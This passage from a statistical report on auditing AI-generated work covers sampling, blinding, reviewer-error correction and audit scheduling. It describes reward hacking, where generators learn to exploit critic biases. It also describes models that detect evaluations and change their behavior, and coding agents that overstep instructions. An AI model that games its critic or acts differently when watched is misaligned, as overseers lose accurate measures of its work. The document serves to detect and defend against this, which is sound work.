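The choice of sample also reversed a comparison between prompts. By the audit's labels, models in the representative sample made unsupported claims 25 percentage points more often under Authority than under another prompt, Existence, but 5 points less often in the enriched sample. The samples were small, and many of the confidence intervals for precision overlap. The labels also came from an AI rater, so the figures are weak evidence of the scorer's accuracy, but they show how much a conclusion can depend on the sample.

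Crayton did not reweight the enriched sample, because it was meant for finding failures, and recommends a separate sample for estimating rates. With 200 reviews, a company might draw 120 outputs at random, pick the other 80 because they look most suspicious, and estimate the flaw rate from the 120 alone. This uses somewhat less of the available information than a weighted design, but investigators can follow hunches when picking the 80 without working out selection probabilities.

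Lim and Neo (2026) did reweight their results in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, but their sample was much smaller. They used three AI judges, each of which looked for one way in which a coding agent can overstep its instructions. A human annotator checked each judge by reviewing ten transcripts: four in which the judge had found the behavior, three in which it had not, and three borderline cases. Lim and Neo then weighted the results by the sizes of these strata.

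One judge looked for agents that edited files when the user had only asked questions. The annotator agreed with it on 7 of 10 transcripts, but the judge's weighted precision was only 0.55. All three disagreements arose because the annotator had ignored edits to comments and documentation, which the written criteria counted. Lim and Neo concluded that the judge had been right, so one person's misreading of the criteria had made it look wrong in almost half of its findings.

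The other two judges matched the annotator on every transcript the annotator could decide, ten transcripts for one judge and eight for the other. Even if the ten had been a simple random sample, a judge that errs on 26% of transcripts would have a 5% chance of making no mistakes on them. Lim and Neo say they meant the check to reveal large errors in the judges, not to bound the error rate tightly.

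### Rejected outputs

An audit of approved outputs cannot show how much valid work the critic rejects, and this loss matters most when valid work is rare. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) considers AI systems that propose many solutions to open research problems, few of them valid. A critic that wrongly rejects one might discard the only valid solution. Nie, Ye and colleagues therefore limit the share of valid solutions the critic may reject and, within that limit, try to reject as many invalid ones as possible. A company can check whether its critic stays within such a limit only by having experts read rejected outputs.

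Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, sampled both proofs that their critic had approved and proofs it had rejected. The critic, a language model, reviewed each proof eight times and approved it only if no review found an error. The researchers drew 600 proofs across six mathematical subjects, aiming for equal numbers from four groups: proofs to which none, one, two to seven, or all eight of the reviews objected. One mathematician judged all 600, and another independently judged 180 of them. A third settled disagreements, low-confidence verdicts and cases that an annotator had marked as impossible to judge.

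After weighting, 8.7% of the approved proofs had a substantive error and 18.1% of the rejected proofs were sound. Since the critic approved 42.3% of the proofs, these rates imply that it caught about 93% of the flawed proofs and wrongly rejected about 21% of the sound ones. An audit of approved proofs alone could have measured only the 8.7% error rate. The generators had not trained against this critic, so none of these figures describes critic-optimized work.

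Weighting the three rejected strata by size lowered the estimated share of sound proofs from 31% to 18.1%. The difference was large because proofs with eight objections were about four times as common as proofs with one, but the audit reviewed 150 of each. The strata were still useful because they showed that experts accepted 68.4% of the proofs with a single objection. Someone deciding whether to approve such proofs would know that about 30% of them would be flawed.

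A balanced sample, with equal numbers of sound and flawed outputs, is an efficient way to estimate a critic's detection and false-alarm rates, but it does not give the flaw rate of approved work. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) used a balanced set of 200 cases to audit an automatic verifier, which approved two of the 100 flawed cases and rejected two of the 100 sound ones, an error rate of 2% for each group. If half of all real submissions were sound, 2% of the approved ones would be flawed. If only 10% were sound, the verifier would approve 98 sound and 18 flawed submissions out of every 1,000, so 16% of approved work would be flawed.

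### Blinded pairs from before and after optimization

To learn whether optimization improved the work, experts review pairs of reports, one from before training and one from after, without knowing which is which. Both reports in a pair are on the same task, which removes the chance variation caused by some tasks being harder than others.

Suppose training cuts the share of flawed reports from 40% to 25%. On 20% of tasks only the old version's report is flawed, and on 5% only the new version's is. If both versions do the same 200 tasks, the standard error of the 15-point improvement is 3.4 points. If each version does a different set of 200 tasks, the standard error is 4.6 points. Matching the precision of the shared set would then take about 376 tasks for each version.

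The company should draw tasks at random from everything the generator is asked to do. If it selects tasks on which the critic approved the new report, the comparison favors the new version, because only the new reports have passed that filter. A random draw will include some reports the critic rejected, so the pairs measure how much the work improved overall, not how often approved reports are flawed.

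Experts who read the two reports side by side usually say which one they prefer, and Goel and colleagues collected preferences like these for their research plans. If experts instead judge separately whether each report is flawed, the company can compare the two versions and also get a flaw rate for each. It can then assign the two reports on a task to different experts at random, so that a strict reviewer is as likely to get an old report as a new one.

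Related tasks reduce the precision of a paired comparison if one version's advantage is concentrated in a few subjects. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined nine pairs of closely ranked models on a test covering 14 subjects. Allowing for similarity within subjects multiplied the number of questions needed by 1.88 in the median case and by 31.5 in the worst. These multipliers are uncertain because there were so few subjects, but a company that trains mostly on biology tasks is unlikely to learn much about performance in physics from 200 biology pairs.

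### Claims within long reports

A long research report may contain dozens of claims, and checking them all could take days. An audit can instead draw a random sample of reports and then a few claims from each. The audit has to account for the fact that claims from the same report are not independent. For example, if the generator misread a dataset, every claim based on it may be wrong.

The design effect measures how much precision this costs:

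design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of claims reviewed per report, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in verdicts that lies between reports. The correlation is 0 if verdicts within a report are no more alike than verdicts across reports, and 1 if every report is entirely right or entirely wrong. Dividing the number of claims by the design effect gives the number of independent claims that would be equally informative. With ρ = 0.2, 200 claims from 10 reports are as informative as about 42 independent claims, while 200 from 100 reports are as informative as about 167.

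*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) evaluated an AI research system on 102 statements from only three reports. Scientists confirmed 79.4% of the statements overall, but only 57.9% (11 of 19) of those that interpreted or combined results. If the 102 statements were independent, the standard error of the overall figure would be 4.0 percentage points. A correlation of ρ = 0.1 between statements from the same report would raise it to 8.3 points, assuming 34 statements per report. The researchers describe the three reports as representative, which is a weaker basis for generalizing than random selection.

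Measured values of ρ vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a ρ of about 0.74 for school mathematics problems that a benchmark generates by changing the details in templates. A model's score had a standard deviation of 2.65 points between draws of 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.24 points when each draw had 10 problems from each of 10 templates. In the second case, 95% confidence intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time. For coding tasks grouped by software project, the median ρ was 0.034. A company auditing claims should estimate ρ from its own reports, since it can't tell from these benchmarks where in that range its value would fall.

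The usual way to compute a valid interval is to resample whole reports instead of single claims, but this requires a reasonable number of reports. In Qiu's tests, nominal 95% intervals from this method contained the true score 85% of the time with ten problems from each of ten templates, 53% with two software projects and 0% with one. Qiu got better results by taking ρ from earlier data and widening the ordinary interval to match. A first audit has no earlier data, so it is safer to spread the claims over as many reports as the experts have time to open.

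Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, combined claim sampling with oversampling to check whether the numbers in papers by AI research agents came from the experiments the papers described. An automatic checker certified some of the numbers. The researchers then labeled 256 claims from 18 papers, taking about 40% of the sample from the certified group. They weighted each claim by the inverse of its selection probability and resampled whole papers to get their intervals. Of the 85 certified claims that reported actual results, 78 could be traced to the right source.

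Weights are necessary even without oversampling. If an audit takes five claims from every report, a claim in a report with 20 claims is twice as likely to be selected as a claim in a report with 40. Without weights, claims from short reports would count too much in the estimate.

The same flaw rate among claims can produce different flaw rates among reports. Suppose each report has 40 claims and 1% of all claims are flawed. The share of reports with a flawed claim could be as low as 1%, if the flawed claims are all in reports where every claim is wrong, or as high as 40%, if no report has more than one. Some flaws also aren't in any single claim, such as an omitted experiment or a conclusion that doesn't follow from results that are each correct. An audit that samples claims should therefore also have experts judge some complete reports.

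### Blinding the experts

The experts should not know which version of the generator wrote a report, what score the critic gave it or which stratum it came from. An expert who sees a score of 0.97 may read less carefully, and one who knows a report comes from the suspicious group may look harder for faults. The difference between strata would then partly reflect what the experts expected. Fang and colleagues hid the model, its training, the critic's verdict and the number of objections from their mathematicians. Lim and Neo hid the judge's verdict and the agent's identity from their annotator.

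Even when experts can't see the checker's verdicts, the material they review can hint at them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues kept the verdicts in a separate file but showed annotators the three pieces of evidence that best matched each claim, which may have steered them toward the checker's verdicts, though they could also consult other files. Mitchener and colleagues withheld the code and papers that Kosmos had cited, so the scientists had to reproduce each statement or find support for it themselves. This protects against misleading citations, but it takes longer and does not test whether the cited source supports the statement.

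Style is harder to hide. In one experiment described earlier, training made answers four times as long, and a reviewer who had seen a few pairs could probably have told the versions apart. The company can put all reports into one format and, at the end, ask each expert to guess which version produced each report. If the guesses are right much more often than chance, the blinding failed, and the experts' preferences may reflect their opinion of the new version rather than the quality of its reports.

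### Fixing the rule and hiding the draw

The company should write down its sampling rule before anyone sees a verdict, including the set of reports to sample from, the boundaries between strata, the number of reviews in each stratum, and what happens to a report that the experts cannot judge. Otherwise it can redraw the sample until it likes the result. If 5% of reports are flawed, a random sample of 59 will contain no flawed reports about 5% of the time. A team that draws five such samples and presents only the best one has a 22% chance of presenting a sample with no flawed reports.

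Fang and colleagues froze the critic's instructions, the proofs and the sampling procedure before looking at any human label. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) chose 126 reports, both passing and failing, with a hash rule fixed before the researchers called any model. A hash function turns an identifier, such as a file name, into a number that looks random but is always the same for that identifier, so anyone can rerun the rule and confirm that nobody picked the reports by hand.

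If early results will guide the allocation, *CleanScore* (2026) recommends using pilot data rather than the final audit's outcomes. Adding the pilot verdicts to the final estimate is also a problem, because they influenced which reports the company reviewed next. When Liu and colleagues did this on the question-answering systems, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

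The generator also must not be able to detect which outputs experts will review. Lim and Neo note that capable models increasingly detect when they are being evaluated and change their behavior, so an audit that uses specially written tasks may underestimate the flaw rate in everyday work.

Their own method starts from real coding sessions and has an AI auditor continue them. An AI judge compared transcripts with genuine ones and picked which looked more realistic. It chose scenarios an auditor had invented from scratch 29% of the time, continuations of real sessions 42%, and the real sessions themselves 43%. In 900 continuations, no agent said outright that it was in a test, and five voiced some suspicion. The count includes only suspicions the agents wrote down, so it could be too low.

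A company auditing its own generator has an easier option. It can let the generator do its ordinary work and draw the sample afterward, so the generator cannot react to the selection. The generator might still learn that some kinds of task are more likely to be audited, so every kind should have a real chance of selection. If the company uses a hash rule, it should include a secret number in the hash and reveal it only after the audit. Otherwise, a generator with access to the rule and the report's file name could work out whether experts will read the report.

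## Turning expert verdicts into an estimate

The simplest estimate of the flaw rate is the share of sampled reports that the experts marked as flawed, weighted if some reports were more likely to be selected. An AI critic can give a verdict on every report, including the thousands that nobody read, and these verdicts can make the estimate more precise even if the critic is not very accurate.

### Correcting the critic's average

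Survey statisticians call the method the difference estimator. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, generalized it to work with predictions from any machine-learning system. For a flaw rate, it is:

flaw rate = critic's average over all outputs + average of (expert verdict − critic verdict) in the audited sample

A verdict counts as 1 for flawed and 0 for sound. The yes-or-no verdicts of the critic that approved the reports add nothing to the estimate, because they are 0 for every approved report and the formula then returns the experts' own count. The company needs a graded score or a second critic that played no part in the optimization.

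Suppose a second critic flags 1,200 of the 10,000 approved reports, or 12%. In a random sample of 200, it flags 24. The experts agree that 20 of those are flawed, clear the other 4, and find 12 flawed reports that the critic passed. The critic's rate is therefore too low by (12 − 4)/200, or 4 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 16%.

The experts marked 32 of the 200 reports as flawed, so their count alone also gives 16%. The two estimates differ when the sample is unrepresentative. If the sample had contained only 16 correctly flagged reports instead of 20, the experts' count would have given 14%. The difference estimator would still have given 16%, because it uses the critic's verdicts on all 10,000 reports to correct for the shortage of flagged reports in the sample.

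The variance of the estimate has two parts:

variance = (variance of the differences)/n + (variance of the critic's verdicts)/N

Here n is the number of audited reports (200) and N is the number the critic judged (10,000). The differences are +1 for 12 reports, −1 for 4 and 0 for the rest, so their variance is 0.0784. The standard error is 2.0 points, compared with 2.6 using the expert verdicts alone, and the 95% interval is 16% ± 3.9 points. Almost all of the estimate's variance comes from the differences, so having the critic judge a million reports would barely narrow the interval.

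Angelopoulos and colleagues assume nothing about how accurate the predictions are. A bad critic widens the interval but doesn't invalidate it. They do assume that the audited outputs are drawn at random from the same population as the rest, and that the critic is independent of the audit data. If the company tuned its second critic on the 200 expert verdicts until it matched them all, every difference between critic and expert would be zero. The formula would then return the critic's raw average, even if the critic still made many errors on the other 9,800 reports.

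### The limit on savings

Using the critic helps less the more often it disagrees with the experts. Suppose a less accurate critic also flags 24 of the 200 reports, but the experts agree with only 12 of those flags and find flaws in 20 reports that it passed. The estimate is still 16%, but the standard error is now 2.8 points, which is larger than it would be without the critic.

*PPI++* (2023) avoids this by weighting the critic's verdicts. A weight of 0 uses only the experts' verdicts, and a weight of 1 gives the difference estimator. The method picks the weight that minimizes the estimate's variance, so the estimate is essentially never worse than either.

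| | Disagreements in 200 reports | Standard error, unweighted | Standard error, weighted | Expert-only reviews for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better critic | 16 | 2.0 points | 1.9 points | 364 |
| Worse critic | 32 | 2.8 points | 2.4 points | 226 |

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a ceiling on this gain. If ρ is the correlation between the critic's verdicts and the experts', the critic can multiply the effective number of expert reviews by at most

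1 / (1 − ρ²)

no matter how many outputs it judges. For the two critics in the table, ρ² is 0.46 and 0.12, so the ceilings are 1.85 and 1.13.

Their main theorem is that a critic can at most double the effective number of expert reviews if it agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the generator's outputs are sound. Even a critic that approves everything can meet the second condition. If 95% of approved reports are sound, it agrees with perfect experts 95% of the time. A critic has to agree with them more often than that before it can more than double the effective number of reviews, so good work is especially hard to audit with few expert reviews.

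The proof assumes yes-or-no verdicts, uniform random sampling and an unbiased estimator that does not model individual tasks. For graded scores, the researchers prove a similar limit only for the weighted difference estimator. Stratified sampling can do somewhat better. Larger savings are possible when judging the work is much easier than doing it. For example, if the critic makes half as many mistakes as the generator, the limit rises from two to four.

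In experiments on a multiple-choice benchmark, yes-or-no verdicts allowed more than a twofold gain only when the best models of the time judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. The gain was often well below twofold. The ceiling on the gain depends only on the correlation between the critic's verdicts and the experts', so a critic newer than these old models raises it only if its verdicts track the experts' more closely.

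A high agreement rate does not guarantee any saving. Suppose 5% of reports are flawed and a critic flags 5% at random. It agrees with the experts 90.5% of the time and its average matches the true flaw rate, yet its verdicts contain no information about which reports are flawed. High agreement doesn't rule out serious bias either. A critic that agrees with the experts on 92% of reports can misstate the flaw rate by up to 8 points in either direction. Without expert corrections, it can reliably rank two generators only if their flaw rates differ by more than 16 points.

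### When the experts make mistakes

The difference estimator gives the share of reports that the experts would mark as flawed if they read all of them. This isn't the true flaw rate if they miss flaws or see flaws that aren't there. The observed rate combines the flawed reports they catch with the sound ones they wrongly mark:

observed rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

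Solving for the true rate gives:

true flaw rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. Suppose experts mark 10% of reports as flawed, with a detection rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The true flaw rate is then (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.40 − 0.05), or 14.3%. Out of 1,000 reports, 143 are flawed, and the experts catch 57 of them. They also wrongly mark 43 of the 857 sound reports, for a total of 100 marked. Although 43% of their marks are wrong, the observed rate is still lower than the true rate.

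With these two rates, false alarms and misses would cancel at a true flaw rate of 7.7%. An observed rate can therefore be nearly right even if many individual verdicts are wrong. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for solutions to science problems that reached the correct answer by an invalid shortcut. Their AI detector flagged 32.4% of solutions and experts flagged 35.2%. But the detector caught only 61% of the solutions the experts flagged, and the two disagreed on about a quarter of all solutions.

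Correcting for reviewer error also makes the estimate less precise, because it divides the sampling error by the gap between the detection and false-alarm rates. For an observed rate of 10% in 200 reports, the standard error is 2.1 points. Dividing by a gap of 0.35 raises it to 6.1 points, even if the company knows both rates exactly.

In practice, the company has to estimate both rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a variance formula that includes the uncertainty in those estimates. If the company measured detection on 50 reports known to be flawed and false alarms on 100 known to be sound, the standard error would be about 8.6 points and the 95% interval would run from 0% to about 31%. The false-alarm rate adds more of the uncertainty than the detection rate because most reports are sound, and a small change in that rate affects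 all the sound ones.

If the detection and false-alarm rates are equal, the denominator is zero and the verdicts can't be used to estimate the flaw rate. The correction also fails when a reviewer marks nothing, because with an observed rate of zero the formula gives zero or a negative number. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a set of outputs from commercial transaction agents in which an AI judge found no defects, while human review confirmed 23.

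A company whose experts find no flaws should therefore calculate an upper bound on the flaw rate. The earlier bound of about 1.5% for a clean sample of 200 assumed perfect detection. If the experts detect 20% of flawed outputs and raise no false alarms, the bound rises to 7.4%.

### An improvement that did not happen

Continue the example in which experts mark 10% of reports and the true flaw rate is 14.3%. The company then trains its generator further. The true flaw rate stays the same, but the remaining flaws are harder to see, and the experts' detection rate falls from 40% to 20%. Their observed rate is now

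0.20 × 14.3% + 0.05 × 85.7% = 7.1%

The company would report that flaws had fallen by more than a quarter, even though none of the work had improved. The flaw rate could even have risen to 33.3% while the experts still marked 10% of reports.

A larger audit would make the company more confident of an improvement that did not happen. Chance could easily explain a drop from 10% to 7.1% with 200 reports in each audit, but with about 740 in each, the same drop would be statistically significant.

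If the company corrects the second audit with the detection rate it measured before the training, it gets (7.1% − 5%)/(40% − 5%), or 6.1%. This increases the apparent improvement from 2.9 points to 8.2, because the correction divides the change by 0.35 even though the change came entirely from experts missing more flaws. The company needs the new detection rate to get the right answer, which is (7.1% − 5%)/(20% − 5%) = 14.3%.

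The share of flaws that reviewers catch can fall even if they are just as skilled and careful as before. Suppose they catch 70% of obvious flaws and 10% of subtle ones. If half of all flaws are subtle, they catch 40% overall. If training removes obvious flaws and introduces subtle ones until five in six are subtle, they catch 20%. Optimization against a critic could easily cause this shift, because it removes the flaws the critic detects, and experts may catch many of the same ones.

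Medical researchers call this problem the spectrum effect. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* explains that a test's detection rate depends on how severe the disease is in the patients tested. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) says that a test developed where a disease is common will typically detect a smaller share of cases where the disease is rarer. Likewise, a detection rate measured on an early generator's careless errors may overestimate the rate for a later generator's errors.

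Lee and colleagues show that old detection and false-alarm rates remain usable if only the number of flaws changes, such as when half as many reports contain the same kinds of flaw. The formula fails when reviewers become more or less likely to notice a typical flaw or to mark a sound report as flawed.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how large the errors can be when the same judge error rates are used to correct two models' scores. Two AI judges graded the models' answers to biology questions with known solutions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers. When Fiedler measured each judge's error rates once and used them for both models, the corrected estimates put Gemma behind by 33.0 points with one judge and 21.8 with the other. Both 95% intervals excluded zero. The uncorrected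 scores also put Gemma behind, but by only 12.7 and 11.5 points.

Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the first judge's interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. With separate labels for each model, the weighted difference estimator correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 and 13.7 points. These were AI judges, but the same arithmetic applies to human reviewers.

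Crayton also found that reviewer error can account for part of a measured change. An automatic scorer found 9.3 points more unsupported claims when a prompt expressed certainty than when it was neutral. A separate AI rater, labeling the same 300 pairs of answers, found a difference of 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero.

A company should therefore remeasure its reviewers' detection and false-alarm rates on outputs from the new version, for instance by planting errors. If it can't, it can publish the flaw rate that each plausible detection rate implies. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, an observed flaw rate of 7.1% implies a true rate of 6.1% if reviewers detect 40% of flawed outputs, 14.3% if they detect 20%, and 21.4% if they detect 15%.

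### Disagreement among experts

Having two experts judge the same report, without seeing each other's verdicts first, shows how much a verdict depends on who gives it. Ren and colleagues instead had one expert label each solution and then review their own labels, which can catch slips but can't show whether another expert would have disagreed.

The raw agreement rate can be misleading when flaws are rare. Suppose two experts each mark 20 of 200 reports as flawed, and 10 of those are the same reports. They agree on 180 reports, or 90%. But if each had marked 20 reports at random, they would still have agreed 82% of the time on average. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

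κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar statistic that also handles more than two reviewers and missing verdicts.

Small samples make either statistic unreliable. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), two biology experts and an AI judge checked 20 repaired descriptions of biological pathways for remaining errors. Alpha between expert and judge was 0.9 for one expert and 1.0 for the other. In a balanced set of 20, a single disagreement lowers alpha from 1.0 to 0.9. The paper presents these figures as a sanity check, not a precise measurement.

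Experts can disagree because the criteria are unclear as well as because someone made a mistake. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people using the same written criteria could not reliably tell a partial correction from an unchanged or worsened answer. The paper attributes this to the criteria and bases its results on a simpler two-way distinction. Auditors can find such problems in a pilot and rewrite the criteria before judging the real sample. If experts still disagree about what counts as a flaw, the company should report that disagreement, because no single flaw rate describes the work.

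When two verdicts conflict, the company needs a rule for combining them, and the choice of rule can change the result more than training does. The table applies four rules to the earlier example, where the true flaw rate is 14.3%. It assumes that experts make mistakes independently.

| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Observed flaw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 40% | 5% | 10.0% |
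| Flawed if either of two experts marks it | 64% | 9.8% | 17.5% |
| Flawed only if both mark it | 16% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| Majority of three experts | 35% | 0.7% | 5.7% |

The company must choose the rule for combining verdicts before the audit and use it for every version it compares. A majority vote is a poor choice for subtle flaws because, when each expert has less than an even chance of noticing a flaw, a majority is even less likely to notice it than one expert is. Adjudication, in which a third expert settles a disagreement between the first two, can work better if the third expert reads their reasons, because checking a flaw that someone has pointed out is usually easier than finding it.

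High agreement does not show that the experts are right, because they may all miss the same flaws. Suppose two experts each detect 40% of flaws and wrongly mark 5% of sound reports. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 85% of reports, kappa is only 0.17, and together they catch 64% of the flaws. If they instead both catch the same 40% of flaws, agreement rises to 92% and kappa to 0.55, but together they catch only that 40%.

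Adjudication also fails to catch errors that both reviewers miss, because reports they both passed don't go to the third expert. The company could send a random sample of those reports to a third expert anyway, preferably one with different training.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a study in which 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism about 20% of the time, compared with about 5 to 8% when at least one reviewer was human. GPT-5.4 judged which criticisms matched, and correcting for its errors lowers the 5 to 8% figures further. A paper can have many separate faults, so the low overlap between human reviewers does not mean that their criticisms were wrong. It does suggest that a second human reviewer would add more new criticisms than a second AI reviewer.

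Disagreement can still show how fragile a result is. Crayton's two AI raters disagreed on 57 of 1,200 labels, or 4.75%. The 2.3-point difference between prompts would disappear if 7 of the 600 labels behind it changed, or 1.2%. A 16.7-point difference in another comparison would take 50 changes to erase, or 8.3%. An audit can run the same test on its experts' verdicts, but the test covers only observed disagreements. To measure what all the experts miss, the company needs outputs whose flaws it already knows.

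## Audit frequency and cost

An audit result applies to the version of the generator and critic that produced the sampled reports. It can stay valid for months if the company changes neither, or go out of date within days if training continues. The company should therefore schedule audits mainly by how much optimization has happened since the last one, and also set a maximum time between audits.

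### Scheduling by amount of optimization

Suppose a company audits on the first of every month. It trains its generator for 50 steps in March and, with more computing power, for 500 in April. The generator has far more opportunity to learn an exploit in April, even though the two months are about equally long.

The number of training steps before a model learns to exploit its critic varies widely. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers planted a known bias in a critic and trained a small model against it, using eight combinations of bias and task. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. Exploitation took hold at step 68 when the critic favored blessings in medical answers, but not until step 478 when it favored self-praise in an instruction-following task. In five of the six runs, the incidence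 of the exploit grew by at least 40% over the next 100 steps.

Models began exploiting a critic's bias sooner when the feature it favored tended to accompany good work, possibly because training reinforced the two together. A company doesn't know its critic's biases, so it can't predict when exploitation will start. If it audits every 50 training steps from the beginning, an exploit can continue for at most 50 steps before experts sample the outputs it affects.

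The critic's score is a poor guide to when to audit. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a generator against their weak critic on medical questions, the generator's results on HealthBench, an outside benchmark, peaked at step 200. By step 450 the generator had lost a quarter of its HealthBench gain, yet the critic's score was at or near its highest at the end of training.

Developers can miss the best point to stop training even when they use a measure based on human labels. In *RecurSE* (2026), a critic's verdicts and a component that checks its evaluations both improved until about step 130. After that, verdict accuracy kept rising, reaching 75.9% at step 200, but the checker got worse. A developer who looked only at verdict accuracy would have chosen the over-optimized version from step 200.

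Training steps are comparable only within one setup. KL divergence from the original generator is a more general measure. Gao and colleagues found that it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps when training doesn't penalize it. Their formulas for quality use the square root of KL divergence, which therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Audits at equal step intervals are thus also spaced roughly evenly in that square root.

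With best-of-n selection, KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Each tenfold increase, such as from 100 candidates to 1,000, adds about 2.3 nats. A company that selects this way should audit after each tenfold increase, or more often if it suspects a rare exploit.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than selection to achieve similar gains, so the two methods need different KL thresholds. They also point out that a small, well-aimed adjustment can change behavior a lot while adding little KL divergence, so the company should also audit whenever the critic's average score has risen by a set amount.

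The amount of data used to train a critic gives a rough idea of how much optimization the critic can support. In the model proposed by Aouad and colleagues, the supportable KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of training comparisons, and optimizing further risks making the work worse. Ten times as many comparisons support about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, the same amount that a tenfold increase in candidates adds. A company that wants to search ten times as many candidates would need about ten times as much critic data. The model doesn't give an absolute limit, because that depends on how far comparisons on one task carry over to another, but it suggests auditing early when the search grows faster than the data.

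When an AI revises its output repeatedly, it is natural to schedule audits by round of revision. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 write advice for rice farmers from an analysis of 28 fields in Japan and then revise it ten times. Twelve crop scientists scored all 11 versions in random order. The average score rose by about a third to a peak at round 3, but by round 10 it had fallen below that of the unrevised advice. This is a single case study, but it shows why a company that allows ten rounds of revision can't rely on an audit of the first three.

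Yamaguchi and colleagues also had 14 AI models score the versions. The models overrated the advice on every criterion but ranked the rounds in largely the same order as the experts did, so AI scores may help decide which rounds experts should examine.

Even with little or no new training, an audit is warranted when the company changes the critic, its instructions, or the mix of tasks, or when it merges improvements it had tested separately. Scheduled audits are also useful because users may start asking for different kinds of reports, or a supplier may update the model behind the critic. An audit every quarter would limit how long such a change could go unnoticed.

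### What developers have done

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example of frequent human review at Anthropic, where researchers updated their models about once a week. Crowdworkers chatted with the newest models and picked the better of two responses. The researchers then retrained the critic on those choices and trained new generators against it. This schedule meant that people judged recent outputs, but their choices were used as training data and so were not a held-out audit.

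Bai and colleagues also checked the results by having crowdworkers compare snapshots of a model from different points in its training. The snapshots improved, but less than the critic's scores predicted. The researchers describe this kind of test as potentially slow and expensive, so they also tried a cheaper one. They split their comparison data in half, trained a critic on each half, and optimized generators against one critic while scoring them with the other. The two critics' scores matched up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the critic used for optimization gave higher scores. The researchers caution that the critics may share weaknesses, so the true divergence could have begun earlier.

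In recent work, most expert checks happen once, at the end of a project. Goel and colleagues ran theirs on the final version of their generator. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports a single blinded audit, on 100 science questions reserved for the purpose. The annotator preferred the trained model's answer on 72 questions and the original model's on 6, with 13 ties and 9 unsure. When both the annotator and the AI judge had a preference, they agreed on 69 of 72 questions. The researchers kept these labels out of training, so the audit supports the gain at that point in training, but it doesn't cover later checkpoints.

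*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes regular audits throughout training. Its developers examined records of AI agents at work for signs of reward hacking and used what they found to repair the training environments. Separately, an AI grader gave confirmed hacks a reward of zero, and their share stayed below 2%, though this figure includes only hacks the process could recognize. The audits improved the system, but they did not provide held-out evidence about it because their findings changed the training.

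None of these projects combined a regular schedule with held-out expert verdicts. Repeating such audits produces more false alarms, and reusing the same audit set makes its results less trustworthy.

### False alarms from repeated audits

Suppose a generator's flaw rate stays acceptable, and each audit has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. After ten audits with fresh samples, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the company instead combines each new batch of reviews with all the earlier ones and tests the combined sample each time, the chance is about 19%, because successive tests share most of their data.

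The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the audits. With ten planned audits, each gets 0.5%. If the company doesn't know how many there will be, it can allow 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on, and the total will never exceed 5%. Raising an alarm then takes stronger evidence, so detecting a real problem takes more reviews.

Within a single audit, a sequential test can save reviews by stopping as soon as the answer is clear. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard version in the 1940s. Suppose the company would accept a flaw rate of 5% but not 15%. It reviews randomly drawn reports one at a time and keeps a running total:

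flawed report: add ln(0.15/0.05) = 1.10

sound report: add ln(0.85/0.95) = −0.11

Each number is the logarithm of how many times as likely that verdict is at a 15% flaw rate as at 5%. The company raises an alarm if the total reaches 2.94 and passes the version if it falls to −2.94. These limits keep the chances of a false alarm and of a wrong pass at about 5% each, even though the company checks the total after every review.

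Three flawed reports among the first six would raise an alarm, and 27 sound reports in a row would pass the version. On average, the test needs roughly 55 reviews if the true flaw rate is 5% and 45 if it is 15%. A test with a fixed sample size and the same error rates needs about 95. If the company plans ten audits and therefore allows only a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the averages rise to roughly 60 reviews at the 5% rate and 75 at the 15% rate.

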